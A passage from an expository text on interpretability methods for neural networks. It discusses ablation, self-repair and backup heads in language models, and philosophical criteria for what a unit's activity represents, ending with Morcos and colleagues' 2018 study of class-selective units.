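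The brain's control of eye movements is arranged similarly. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes an animal's eyes jump. Permanently destroying one of these areas impairs the movements only temporarily, but destroying both impairs them persistently.

Cumulative ablation can detect redundancy. The researcher removes more and more units and plots the score as it falls. Morcos and colleagues did this in several random orders, because the order determines which unit seems responsible. In the example above, the whole drop would be attributed to whichever unit was removed second. Testing every combination avoids this problem but quickly becomes impractical, since six units have 64 combinations of kept and removed units and 20 units have more than a million.

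*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 combinations of kept and removed neurons in a group of six connected with the pattern "an" plus a vowel. It measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the original. Removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so no single neuron was essential. In another group, involved in copying from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

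Trained networks often show a milder form of the effect in the two-unit example. In the digit classifier, Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

### Self-repair in language models

In the two-unit example, the remaining unit does what it did before the ablation, but in language models, later components can change their output and restore part of what was lost. Researchers call this self-repair.

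In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

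Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the preferred answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also fairly regular, and at layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

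Self-repair in Chinchilla must have some cause other than dropout, a training method that switches off random units, because DeepMind trained the model without it. Dropout had been an obvious candidate, since Morcos and colleagues had argued that it encourages a network to keep just enough copies of its information to survive losing the fraction of units that dropout removes. Their digit classifiers did lose little accuracy until the ablations passed that fraction. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself sometimes breaks components and so favors robustness. They also warned that networks may be more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components, in which case a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

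Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda attributed possibly 30% of the repair to normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. For one head they studied closely, zero ablation caused this amplification on all of the tokens where the head contributed most, and resampling caused it on about 91% of them, so the repair also depends on the replacement value.

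Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a clear example in GPT-2 small of backup heads hiding the effect of an ablation. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name, and the gap between the two names' logits is normally 2.57. Removing all three heads changes the gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

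Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activations and derivatives and no effect when removed alone. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and scores it by how much its effect grows without them. The method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

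Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such components are dormant. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect behind the verdict. They then varied the activation of these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units and directions contributed to the correct verdict. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution $E$ roughly followed a straight line:

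$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, "own" is the contribution at dose zero and $\gamma$ is the slope. Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes "counterweights". One in the model Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the intact network, opposing the verdict, and +3.9 once the main neurons had moved far enough in the other direction. On this account, a component that was already opposing the signal opposes it less as the signal weakens, rather than switching on after an ablation.

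The straight lines also predicted the effects at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held back, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Both results may be right, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and chose later components whose weights pointed to words about truth, while Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text.

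### Sudden silencing in the zebra finch

Self-repair makes an ablation understate a unit's importance, but an ablation can also overstate it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues found this in zebra finches (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). Male zebra finches learn a courtship song and repeat it almost unchanged. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the song's timing. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds.

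After researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, the songs were close to normal when singing resumed two days later. The birds had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song by practice. The earlier result therefore does not prove that Nif produces part of the song.

Recordings showed that HVC's spontaneous activity fell sharply immediately after damage to Nif on one side of the brain. The activity recovered over the following hours, and by the second day the song was back to its earlier form. Otchy and colleagues concluded that HVC could generate the song by itself, but not while adjusting to the sudden loss of its usual input. They found the same pattern in rats trained to press a lever twice with a precise delay: silencing motor cortex ruined the skill, although the skill survives permanent damage to the same area.

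Ablating an artificial unit resembles the first minutes after the drug, because the weights of the other units stay fixed and the network cannot adjust to the missing input as HVC did. It can recover only if it is retrained. Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80% of the feature maps in one layer of an image classifier, and a single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. Unlike the finches, the network had labelled examples to learn from again, so its recovery does not show that the remaining units could already perform the task.

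### Causal relevance and causal role

The Nif experiment showed that the song depended on Nif's activity at that moment, but not what Nif contributed. Hu and colleagues make this distinction one of their principles for inferring mechanisms. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs.

Hu and colleagues place this distinction in a sequence of questions. They start from the premise that every result depends on how researchers measured it. They then ask whether the unit is the right thing to study, whether the network uses the information found there, what role the component plays, how the roles fit together, and which findings still hold when the conditions or the network change. An experiment on mice illustrates how roles fit together. Silencing one side of a brain area that prepares movements disturbed its activity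 only briefly, but after researchers silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Apparently, each side could restore the other.

A unit can be causally relevant without carrying any information about the input. For example, one unit's activation $b$ might be 5 for every image, while a later unit computes $\max(0,\; d + b - 5)$, where $d$ is between 0 and 2 and measures the evidence for a dog. The later unit normally outputs $d$, but setting $b$ to zero makes the sum negative for every image, so the output is always 0 and the network can no longer detect dogs. The constant unit is therefore indispensable under zero ablation, even though its class selectivity index is 0 and it carries 0 bits about the class. Fixing its activation at the mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 5.

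*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few extremely large values in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, the largest more than 10,000 times the typical size. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they hardly vary from one text to another. Setting four of them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to infinity and cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. When the same four were fixed at their means instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depended on these values being present, but not on their small variations between texts.

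A constant activation can also set the scale of the other activations in its layer. If a network divides a layer's activations by their overall size, one large constant value keeps the others small, and removing it amplifies them. The damage then appears throughout the network, even though the constant carries no information about any input.

Very large ablation effects are therefore a reason for caution as well as interest, because a neuron that the model needs for everything may have no special connection to any one task. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Models of about that size also failed all seven of the varied benchmarks tested when such neurons were masked.

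Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this point with circuits, groups of components that seem to matter for a particular task. They studied six tasks in five language models and used zero ablation, checking their conclusions with the mean. Since removing any large group does some harm, they compared each circuit with a random group of the same size and the same mix of components:

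$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random group} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Most circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks passed this test. But with one of the two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

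Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs and working out what else should follow. If a unit supplies a constant offset, fixing it at its mean should do no harm on any input. If the unit detects dogs, fixing it at its mean should make the network worse at telling dogs from other things, and setting it to the value it takes for dogs when the input is a photograph of a bus should raise the probability of "dog".

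## What makes a unit's activity mean something

Researchers often combine selectivity and ablation in a single argument. For example, they might conclude that a unit represents dogs because it fires mostly for dogs and removing it makes the network worse at recognising dogs. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because a unit that responds to something else, such as fur, can also satisfy them.

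### The fur unit

Suppose we have 1,000 test photographs, 100 from each of ten classes, one of which is "dog". A unit's activation is 10 whenever a photograph shows fur and 0 otherwise. Most of the dog photographs show fur, and hardly any of the others do.

| | Fur (unit at 10) | No fur (unit at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 95 photographs | 5 photographs |
| No dog | 5 photographs | 895 photographs |

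The unit's class selectivity index for dogs is 0.99. Suppose later layers raise the probability of "dog" when the unit fires and have little other evidence. Setting the unit to zero will then ruin the network's recognition of dogs. The unit is therefore both selective for dogs and causally important for recognizing them, but this supports the conclusion that it represents fur at least as well as the conclusion that it represents dogs, since the unit matches fur perfectly. The two readings differ on only ten of the thousand photographs, which show furless dogs or furry things that aren't dogs.

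When the network is shown a fur rug, the unit fires at 10 and the network classifies the rug as a dog. Where this error occurs depends on what the unit's activity means. If it means *dog*, the unit's activity is wrong and the later layers responded correctly to a false signal. If it means *fur*, the unit's activity is correct and the error is in the later layers, which treat fur as proof of a dog.

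The unit's activity could also mean *dog or fur rug*, in which case its response is correct for both. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same difficulty with the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. They imagine it responding identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area is a flawless detector of "faces or face-like objects". Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume its task is to identify people.

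Their other example is a simple cell in visual area V1 that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one at a particular angle. We could say that the cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world, or a small element of a visual texture. If carrying information is enough for representation, it represents all three. But what counts as an error depends on which of these the cell represents. A shadow falling across a wall produces an edge in the image where there is no boundary between objects, so the cell's response to it would be an error if the cell represents a boundary, but not if it represents an edge in the image.

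### Ripeness and colour

Some of these ambiguities yield to a better experiment. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record a brain response. The response differs between ripe and unripe apples, so it seems to represent ripeness. But if the apples are a variety that turns red as it ripens, the response may only be tracking colour. The remedy is to use a variety that can be ripe while still green, and then to calculate the conditional sensitivity:

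$$\frac{I(s;r\mid n)}{H(s\mid n)}$$

Here $s$ is ripeness, $r$ is the response and $n$ is colour. Knowing the colour leaves some uncertainty about ripeness, and the result is the share of that uncertainty that knowing the response removes. A response that tracks only colour scores 0.

The fur unit's ordinary sensitivity to whether a dog is present is high, at 0.84. But its sensitivity to dogs conditional on fur is 0, because the unit is always at 10 for furry photographs and at 0 for the others, whether or not they show dogs. Its sensitivity to fur conditional on dogs is 1. These two conditional sensitivities are good evidence for the *fur* reading.

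Like Network Dissection, the test is limited to properties that researchers have thought to include, and a researcher who considers fur may still overlook hair-like texture. The problem also arises in real brain research. Pohl and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether part of the parietal cortex represents the number of items in view or a mixture of number and size. In one brain-imaging study, the number of items that a patch of cortex responded to most strongly changed with the size of the items.

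A response can also carry information without being functional, meaning that the rest of the brain doesn't use it. In the apple example, activity might spill over from the response into a neighbouring area that has no part in the decision. A researcher could tell from recordings of that area whether the apple was ripe, but the person's choice would not depend on the activity there.

Researchers have to intervene to show functionality, and some interventions provide more evidence about content than others. When researchers stimulated neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that preferred a particular direction of motion, the monkey's reports of what it saw shifted toward that direction. This is the specific error we should expect if the neurons' activity means motion in that direction, whereas destroying the neurons would have shown only that motion perception depends on them.

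### Harding's criteria

Pohl and colleagues set aside the philosophical question of what a representation is. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns each into a test for language models. She divides the network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input $s$ into activations $h(s)$, and the downstream part turns these into an output. The activations represent a property $Z$ if

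- they carry information about $Z$,
- the system uses that information to perform its task, and
- they could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$.

She imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Someone suggests that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and what it would mean to misrepresent it.

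The information test uses a probing classifier, or probe, which is a small model trained to read a property from the activations of a larger one. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The probe then has to predict the labels of inputs it has not seen. Its average error, measured as cross-entropy loss in bits, sets a minimum for the information in the activations:

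$$I(Z;h) \;\ge\; H(Z)-\text{loss}$$

In the fur example, the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog is 0.47 bits. The best probe that reads only the fur unit would have a loss of 0.07 bits, so the unit carries at least 0.40 bits about dogs. That probe would be right about 99% of the photographs. A probe for fur would have no loss. The unit therefore meets the information criterion for both properties.

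Testing use is harder, because researchers know every number the downstream layers compute but not how those layers extract a property such as part of speech. Harding therefore uses probes as substitutes for the downstream layers. She considers only probes that resemble what those layers could plausibly do, which usually means linear probes no larger than necessary. She then defines an "ablate" intervention, which is more selective than fixing a unit's activation. It must change the activations so that all of these probes become less certain about $Z$, while the answers of probes for every other property stay nearly the same. She calls the second requirement the control condition.

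If removing information from a network makes its output worse in the expected way, the network was using that information. One of Harding's referees gave an example of what "expected" means. A language model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may be worse, but its predictions still reflect that the subject is singular.

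No experiment can meet the control condition perfectly, since nobody can train a probe for every property. Harding suggests probing for the properties that feature in plausible rival explanations, and comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size. She uses the condition to criticise existing methods such as iterative null space projection, which trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until linear probes fail. A non-linear probe may still recover the property, and the deletions may have damaged information about other properties encoded in overlapping directions.

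The fur unit shows how strict the control condition is. Probes for dogs and for fur read the same number, so any change that makes one less certain also affects the other. Harding accepts that when properties are this closely correlated, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Another option is to test on inputs where the properties are uncorrelated. In a set with equal numbers of photographs in all four cells of the table, the unit carries no information about dogs, so there is none to preserve. Removing the information about fur then lowers the probability of "dog" for the furry dogs, as expected if the network uses fur as evidence of a dog.

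To test for misrepresentation, Harding defines a "correct" intervention, which changes the activations until the probes give the true value of $Z$, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented $Z$. In the BERT example, the researcher would change the activations until the probes classed "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

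In the rug example, lowering the fur unit to 0 makes the dog probe correctly output "no dog", and the network stops classifying the rug as a dog. So the unit seems to have misrepresented the rug as a dog. But the same change makes the fur probe output "no fur", which is false and breaks the control condition. If we test for fur instead, there is nothing to correct. We can use the test to check whether a unit misrepresents a property we have already chosen, but not to choose the property. Harding says that her criteria do little to settle which of several contents a representation has.

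Philosophers also disagree about whether the unit's response to the rug could count as misrepresentation. The unit works exactly as it did during training, and only the input is unusual. Harding calls an environment that supplies such input "uncooperative", and notes that some theories count only internal malfunctions as misrepresentation.

Her criterion also exposes an assumption behind counterfactual replacement, which uses activations from matched inputs. Suppose we replace the unit's activation for the rug with its activation for a bare floor. This corrects the unit only if its activation for the floor is accurate. We can't assume that for a network whose errors we don't understand.

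### Yetman's objection

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the information criterion, splits the use criterion into more specific conditions and drops the misrepresentation criterion. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman presents these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

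The reason for the misrepresentation criterion is that accurate representations are supposed to explain success and inaccurate ones failure. Yetman challenges this reason with two maps of Toronto. A driver with an accurate map who always holds it the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Another driver has a map that shows only the highways correctly, but does perfectly well because he uses only the highways. Accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, which depends on how the system uses the representation, so Yetman sees no need to include misrepresentation in a list of conditions meant to identify representations.

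These examples show that accuracy does not explain success by itself, but the criterion requires only that the activity could be wrong. Both maps meet that requirement, and we could not describe the second one without saying that it gets the side streets wrong.

The objection is more serious for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets on the second map would not help the driver, so the test would miss an obvious inaccuracy. Harding writes that incorrect representations typically, though not always, make performance worse. An intervention that improves the output is therefore reasonable evidence of misrepresentation, but one that changes nothing does not show that the activity was accurate.

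Yetman's conditions don't settle the case of the rug. The fur unit carries information about dogs, and later layers exploit that information to label dogs. It is less clear that the labelling is robust, since it fails for rugs and hairless dogs, but Yetman treats robustness as relative to an environment. BERT, for instance, sometimes classified one sentence as following from another because they shared the same words. This shortcut works on common test sets and fails on sets designed to defeat it, and Yetman allows that it may support robust behaviour on the common ones. By the same standard, the fur unit meets all four conditions for dogs, and arguably for fur as well. Yetman does not try to explain what determines a representation's content.

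That is a good reason to keep the weak form of the criterion. Someone who says that a unit represents dogs should be able to say which of its firings would be mistakes. If they count firing at the rug as a mistake, they disagree with someone who says the unit represents fur, who would count that firing as correct.

Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and calling it a representation should help explain all of those trips. This objection matters much more for a language model than for a classifier that only labels photographs, because a state that represents something for one kind of question may help explain the model's answers to many others.

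### What the activity is for

We might try to decide which firings are mistakes by asking what purpose the activity serves. *Three Aspects of Representation in Neuroscience* (2022), by Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording, reviews how neuroscientists use the word "representation". According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, the paper distinguishes three aspects, each building on the one before: correlation, causal role and purpose. For example, a group of neurons fires whenever a mouse sees a predator, the firing makes the mouse hide or run, and the activity exists so that the mouse will survive.

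*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains why correlation is not enough to determine what a neuron's activity means. Many animals flee when a dark shape looms over them. The activity of the neurons responsible may correlate best with a spreading pattern of darkness, but patterns of light are harmless. The animal flees because looming shapes are sometimes dangerous. Missing a predator is far worse than running from a shadow, so even a well-adapted animal will have many false alarms. Calling them false alarms assumes that the activity is supposed to indicate danger.

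Philosophers have two main ways of saying what something is supposed to do. Backward-looking accounts appeal to history. A heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound, because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. These accounts have trouble with new functions, such as the first use of hands for signing. Forward-looking accounts define a part's function as its contribution to the goals of the whole system. They identify goals as outcomes that the system would adjust its behaviour to reach from many starting points and despite obstacles, but they have to explain which systems have goals.

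The backward-looking account is easy to apply to a trained network's output units, because training ties them to particular labels. It is harder to apply to the fur unit, even though the network's history is short and on record. Training strengthened that unit because firing at fur helped the network label dogs, and this doesn't settle whether the unit is supposed to indicate fur or dogs.

Neurons in a frog's optic tectum respond to small, dark, moving spots and trigger the strike at prey. Some studies report that frogs also attack worm-shaped pieces of cardboard that move like worms, which suggests that the strike depends on shape and movement. Baker, Lange and colleagues note that researchers have known about these neurons for decades but still disagree about whether their activity means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". Swallowing cardboard is a failure for the frog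 because the purpose of the strike is to get food, but that purpose doesn't settle whether the mistake occurred in these neurons or at a later stage.

The 2021 version also had a fourth criterion, exclusivity, which required that the behaviour stop when the representation is absent. Exclusivity is not among the three aspects that Penn Today lists. Leaving it out seems right, since it would rule out any unit with a working backup, and such a unit can still be a cause of the behaviour.

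### Decodable but unused

A network can also contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a unit fires at 10 for every dog and at 0 for everything else, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe could identify dogs perfectly from its activity, yet ablating it would change nothing. This would be true even if every other dog unit had already been removed, whereas ablating a unit with a backup would have an effect once the backup was gone.

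Real cases are less clear-cut, but researchers do find information that a network has no obvious use for. *Use and usability* cites an image classifier that was trained only to name objects, yet a linear probe could read an object's pose from its middle layers. A successful probe may also have detected something other than the property it was trained to detect. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA language model. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate, but some fell below chance on negated versions of the statements. They had probably learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

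The study of Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, provides more convincing evidence. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they added a vector to the activations that flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This showed that the model used the information the probes had found as information about the board.

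However, late in a game, the model often computed its next move before it computed the board state, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. In such positions, a probe could find a board state that had played no part in choosing the move.

Whether unused information counts as a representation depends on which concept of representation a researcher has in mind. *Use and usability* sorts these concepts into three levels. At the first level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. The second level requires the information to be usable, which means that it bears on the system's goals, is in a format that other parts of the system could read, or both. The retina's signals, for example, contain the identity of every object in view, but in such a tangled form that the brain needs several more stages to extract it. The third level requires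 the system to actually use the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues think each level suits a different kind of research, so they do not rank them.

The positions in this section treat the disconnected dog unit as follows.

| Position | Does the disconnected unit represent dogs? |
|---|---|
| Level 1, information | Yes |
| Level 2, usable information | Yes if a readable format is enough; no if other parts must be able to receive it |
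| Level 3, information in use | No |
| Harding | It meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion |
| Yetman | It carries the information but plays no role in behaviour |
| Baker, Lansdell and Kording | Only in the sense of correlation |
| Pohl and colleagues | It is sensitive and specific to dogs but not functional |

The unit also reveals a gap in one of Yetman's arguments. Yetman reasons that if a simple probe can decode some information, a far more complex network must be able to use it. A network may be able to learn to do so, but this one, with its present weights, cannot use the unit at all.

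Working scientists are as divided as the theorists. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers about imaginary brain responses. They varied whether a brain area responded only to faces or also to houses, and whether a wider network used its response. Pohl and colleagues cite the work as evidence that neuroscientists are very unsure which findings support a claim of representation. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker, Lange and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about which level they had in mind when they thought about representations and which they relied on in their publications. Some had a higher level in mind than the one they relied on in publications, but nobody reported the reverse. If that is typical, some researchers whose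 papers report only decodable information believe that the brain uses it.

### The pragmatist view

A pragmatist would say that there is very little disagreement between the rows of the table. On this view, to say that a unit represents dogs is to offer a compact model of its causal connections with the network's inputs and outputs. The model may be good or bad, but "represents" need not name any property of the unit beyond those connections. Harding says that her approach, which puts the tests first, could count as a form of pragmatism. *Use and usability* comes close to the same view, because it accepts so many concepts of representation in neuroscience that there is little point in asking which is the real one. Claims about representation can still be false, because a brain or a network may lack the structure that a given description attributes to it.

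The pragmatist can also explain why scientists use such descriptions. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many routes. An account of its muscles and nerve cells would differ for every route, but an account that attributes to the squirrel a goal and a representation of the feeder's location covers them all and predicts what it will do if its path is blocked.

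For the fur unit, the label "fur" better predicts which new photographs will make it fire, while "dog" better predicts how its firing affects the network's answer. Someone trying to stop the network from calling rugs dogs needs to know both. The pragmatist thinks that once we know them, there is no further fact about what the unit really means. On this view, whether the unit made a mistake about the rug depends partly on what we want to explain. This may not satisfy anyone who hoped that misrepresentation would explain the network's failures, although the causal explanation is complete without it: the rug's fur excited the unit, and the unit raised the probability of "dog".

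For a pragmatist, whether the disconnected unit represents dogs depends on the task. Someone explaining how the network recognises dogs can ignore the unit. An engineer building a new dog detector on top of the network could use it, and could reasonably call it a representation of dogs. Unused signals also interest designers of brain-computer interfaces. According to *Use and usability*, neural activity that reflects an intended movement without driving any muscle is an ideal candidate for controlling a robotic arm.

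## DeepMind's 2018 test of whether selective units matter

The disconnected dog unit is an invented, extreme example, but a trained network could contain many selective units that contribute almost as little. By 2018, researchers had reported selective units such as cat neurons and sentiment neurons, but had rarely compared how selective these units were with how much the network's performance depended on them. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind made that comparison in three image classifiers and found that highly selective units mattered no more than the rest. They suggested that studying such units could be misleading. Other researchers have since reproduced the main measurements, but getting from those measurements to a conclusion about what to study takes several further steps of argument.

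### Memorising and generalising

Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images; selectivity was a secondary subject. They shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could learn those labels only by memorising them. After training, they removed units in random order. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in networks trained with shuffled labels than in networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood the deletions better than the five that did worst. Their main conclusion was that networks that memorise rely more on single directions. They suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so any one deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs.

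If the best networks depend little on any one unit, they may also depend little on the selective units that researchers had described. Morcos and colleagues tested this by removing units one at a time.

### Selectivity and damage

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Small photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 1,000 classes |
| Network | 2 hidden layers of 128 units | 11 convolutional layers of 64 to 512 feature maps | 50-layer residual network |
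| Rank correlation between selectivity and damage | 0.095 | −0.428 | Selective maps did no more damage than others |

Morcos and colleagues calculated each unit's class selectivity index from the test images. They then fixed the unit's activation at zero, ran the test images again and recorded how much the network's loss rose. The loss is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability, so it can rise even if the network's top answer stays the same. In the convolutional networks, they zeroed a whole feature map at a time.

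They compared the two measurements with Spearman's rank correlation. If no two units tie, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s rank for selectivity and its rank for damage. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. In the MNIST network, selectivity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in damage, and removing many of the highly selective units had hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it accounted for about 18%, but in the unexpected direction, with the more selective units doing less damage.

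A negative correlation like this could arise merely from combining units from different layers. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, selectivity rose with depth, and in all three networks removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Suppose three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and do damage of 5, 6 and 7, while three in a late layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and do damage of 1, 2 and 3. Within each layer, damage rises with selectivity and the rank correlation is 1, but across all six units it is −0.54.

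Morcos and colleagues controlled for depth in the two convolutional networks by calculating the correlation between selectivity and damage separately for each layer. The early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship between the two. Depth alone therefore does not explain the CIFAR-10 result. A more likely explanation is that early layers are most useful when they detect edges and textures that help with every class, and units that do this have a low selectivity index.

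The MNIST figure is less conclusive because it covers both hidden layers at once. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to importance across a whole network of this kind, but found it useful within a single layer.

### The repeat with mutual information

Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutual information because their selectivity index is an imperfect measure of information. They describe the results as "a little less consistent". Information and damage seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but overall, mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage.

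This repeat answers the objection that the index undervalues units like unit B, which fires for five classes out of ten. It counts all the information such units carry, and the conclusion is much the same.

Both measures consider each unit by itself, but a unit can be indispensable even if it carries no information about the class on its own. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two classes and two units, each of which is either on or off. Each unit is on for half the images in each class, so neither carries any information about the class by itself. But the image belongs to the first class whenever exactly one of the units is on, and to the second class otherwise. Together the units carry 1 bit of information, enough to determine the class. If either is removed, the network can do no better than chance. Nobody knows how common such pairs were in DeepMind's networks, but they show why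 a unit with puzzling responses may be important.

Researchers who remove units to make networks smaller had already found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights is a good guide to its importance. Morcos and colleagues compared this sum with class selectivity and found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. They said that some units do matter more than others, but that class selectivity is a poor way of finding them.

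### Batch normalization

The other evidence against the importance of selective units came from batch normalization, which makes large networks easier to train by rescaling their activations. Morcos and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without it, and measured selectivity and information in four of each. The networks with batch normalization kept their accuracy much better as units were removed, and their units were less class-selective but more informative about the class.

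Batch normalization seems to replace units like A, which fires only for dogs, with units like B. This may not be the whole explanation, because the networks without batch normalization also had many dead units, which never fire and so carry no information. If batch normalization leaves fewer units dead, that alone would raise the average.

Batch normalization usually improves networks, and in this study it made their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues inferred that highly selective units may be harmful, but said this needed further work. Their caution was justified, because batch normalization changes much else about training, and any of those changes could be responsible for the improvement. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, described such comparisons as indirect and tried the more direct method of penalising or rewarding selectivity itself during training.

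Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization by default in their convolutional networks, so in their main experiment they looked for a link between selectivity and damage in networks where a standard training method had already made high selectivity less common. Such a link is harder to detect when units differ less in selectivity. Amjad and colleagues found clearer links without batch normalization than with it, although their networks were fully connected.

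### From selective to interpretable

Morcos and Barrett (2018) presented the study to a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post published on DeepMind's blog on 21 March 2018. They asked whether neurons that are easier to interpret are also more important. Their example of an easily interpretable neuron is active only for cats, while their example of a "confusing" neuron is active for a seemingly random mix of images. They reported that interpretable neurons are "no more important than confusing neurons" and concluded that researchers must look beyond interpretable neurons to understand deep networks.

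The paper had ended on a similar note. Morcos and colleagues wrote there that methods based on analysing highly selective units, or on finding the inputs that excite single units most, "may be misleading". Put together, the paper and the post suggest this argument:

1. Interpretable units are class-selective units.
2. Removing class-selective units does no more damage than removing other units.
3. So interpretable units are no more important than confusing ones.
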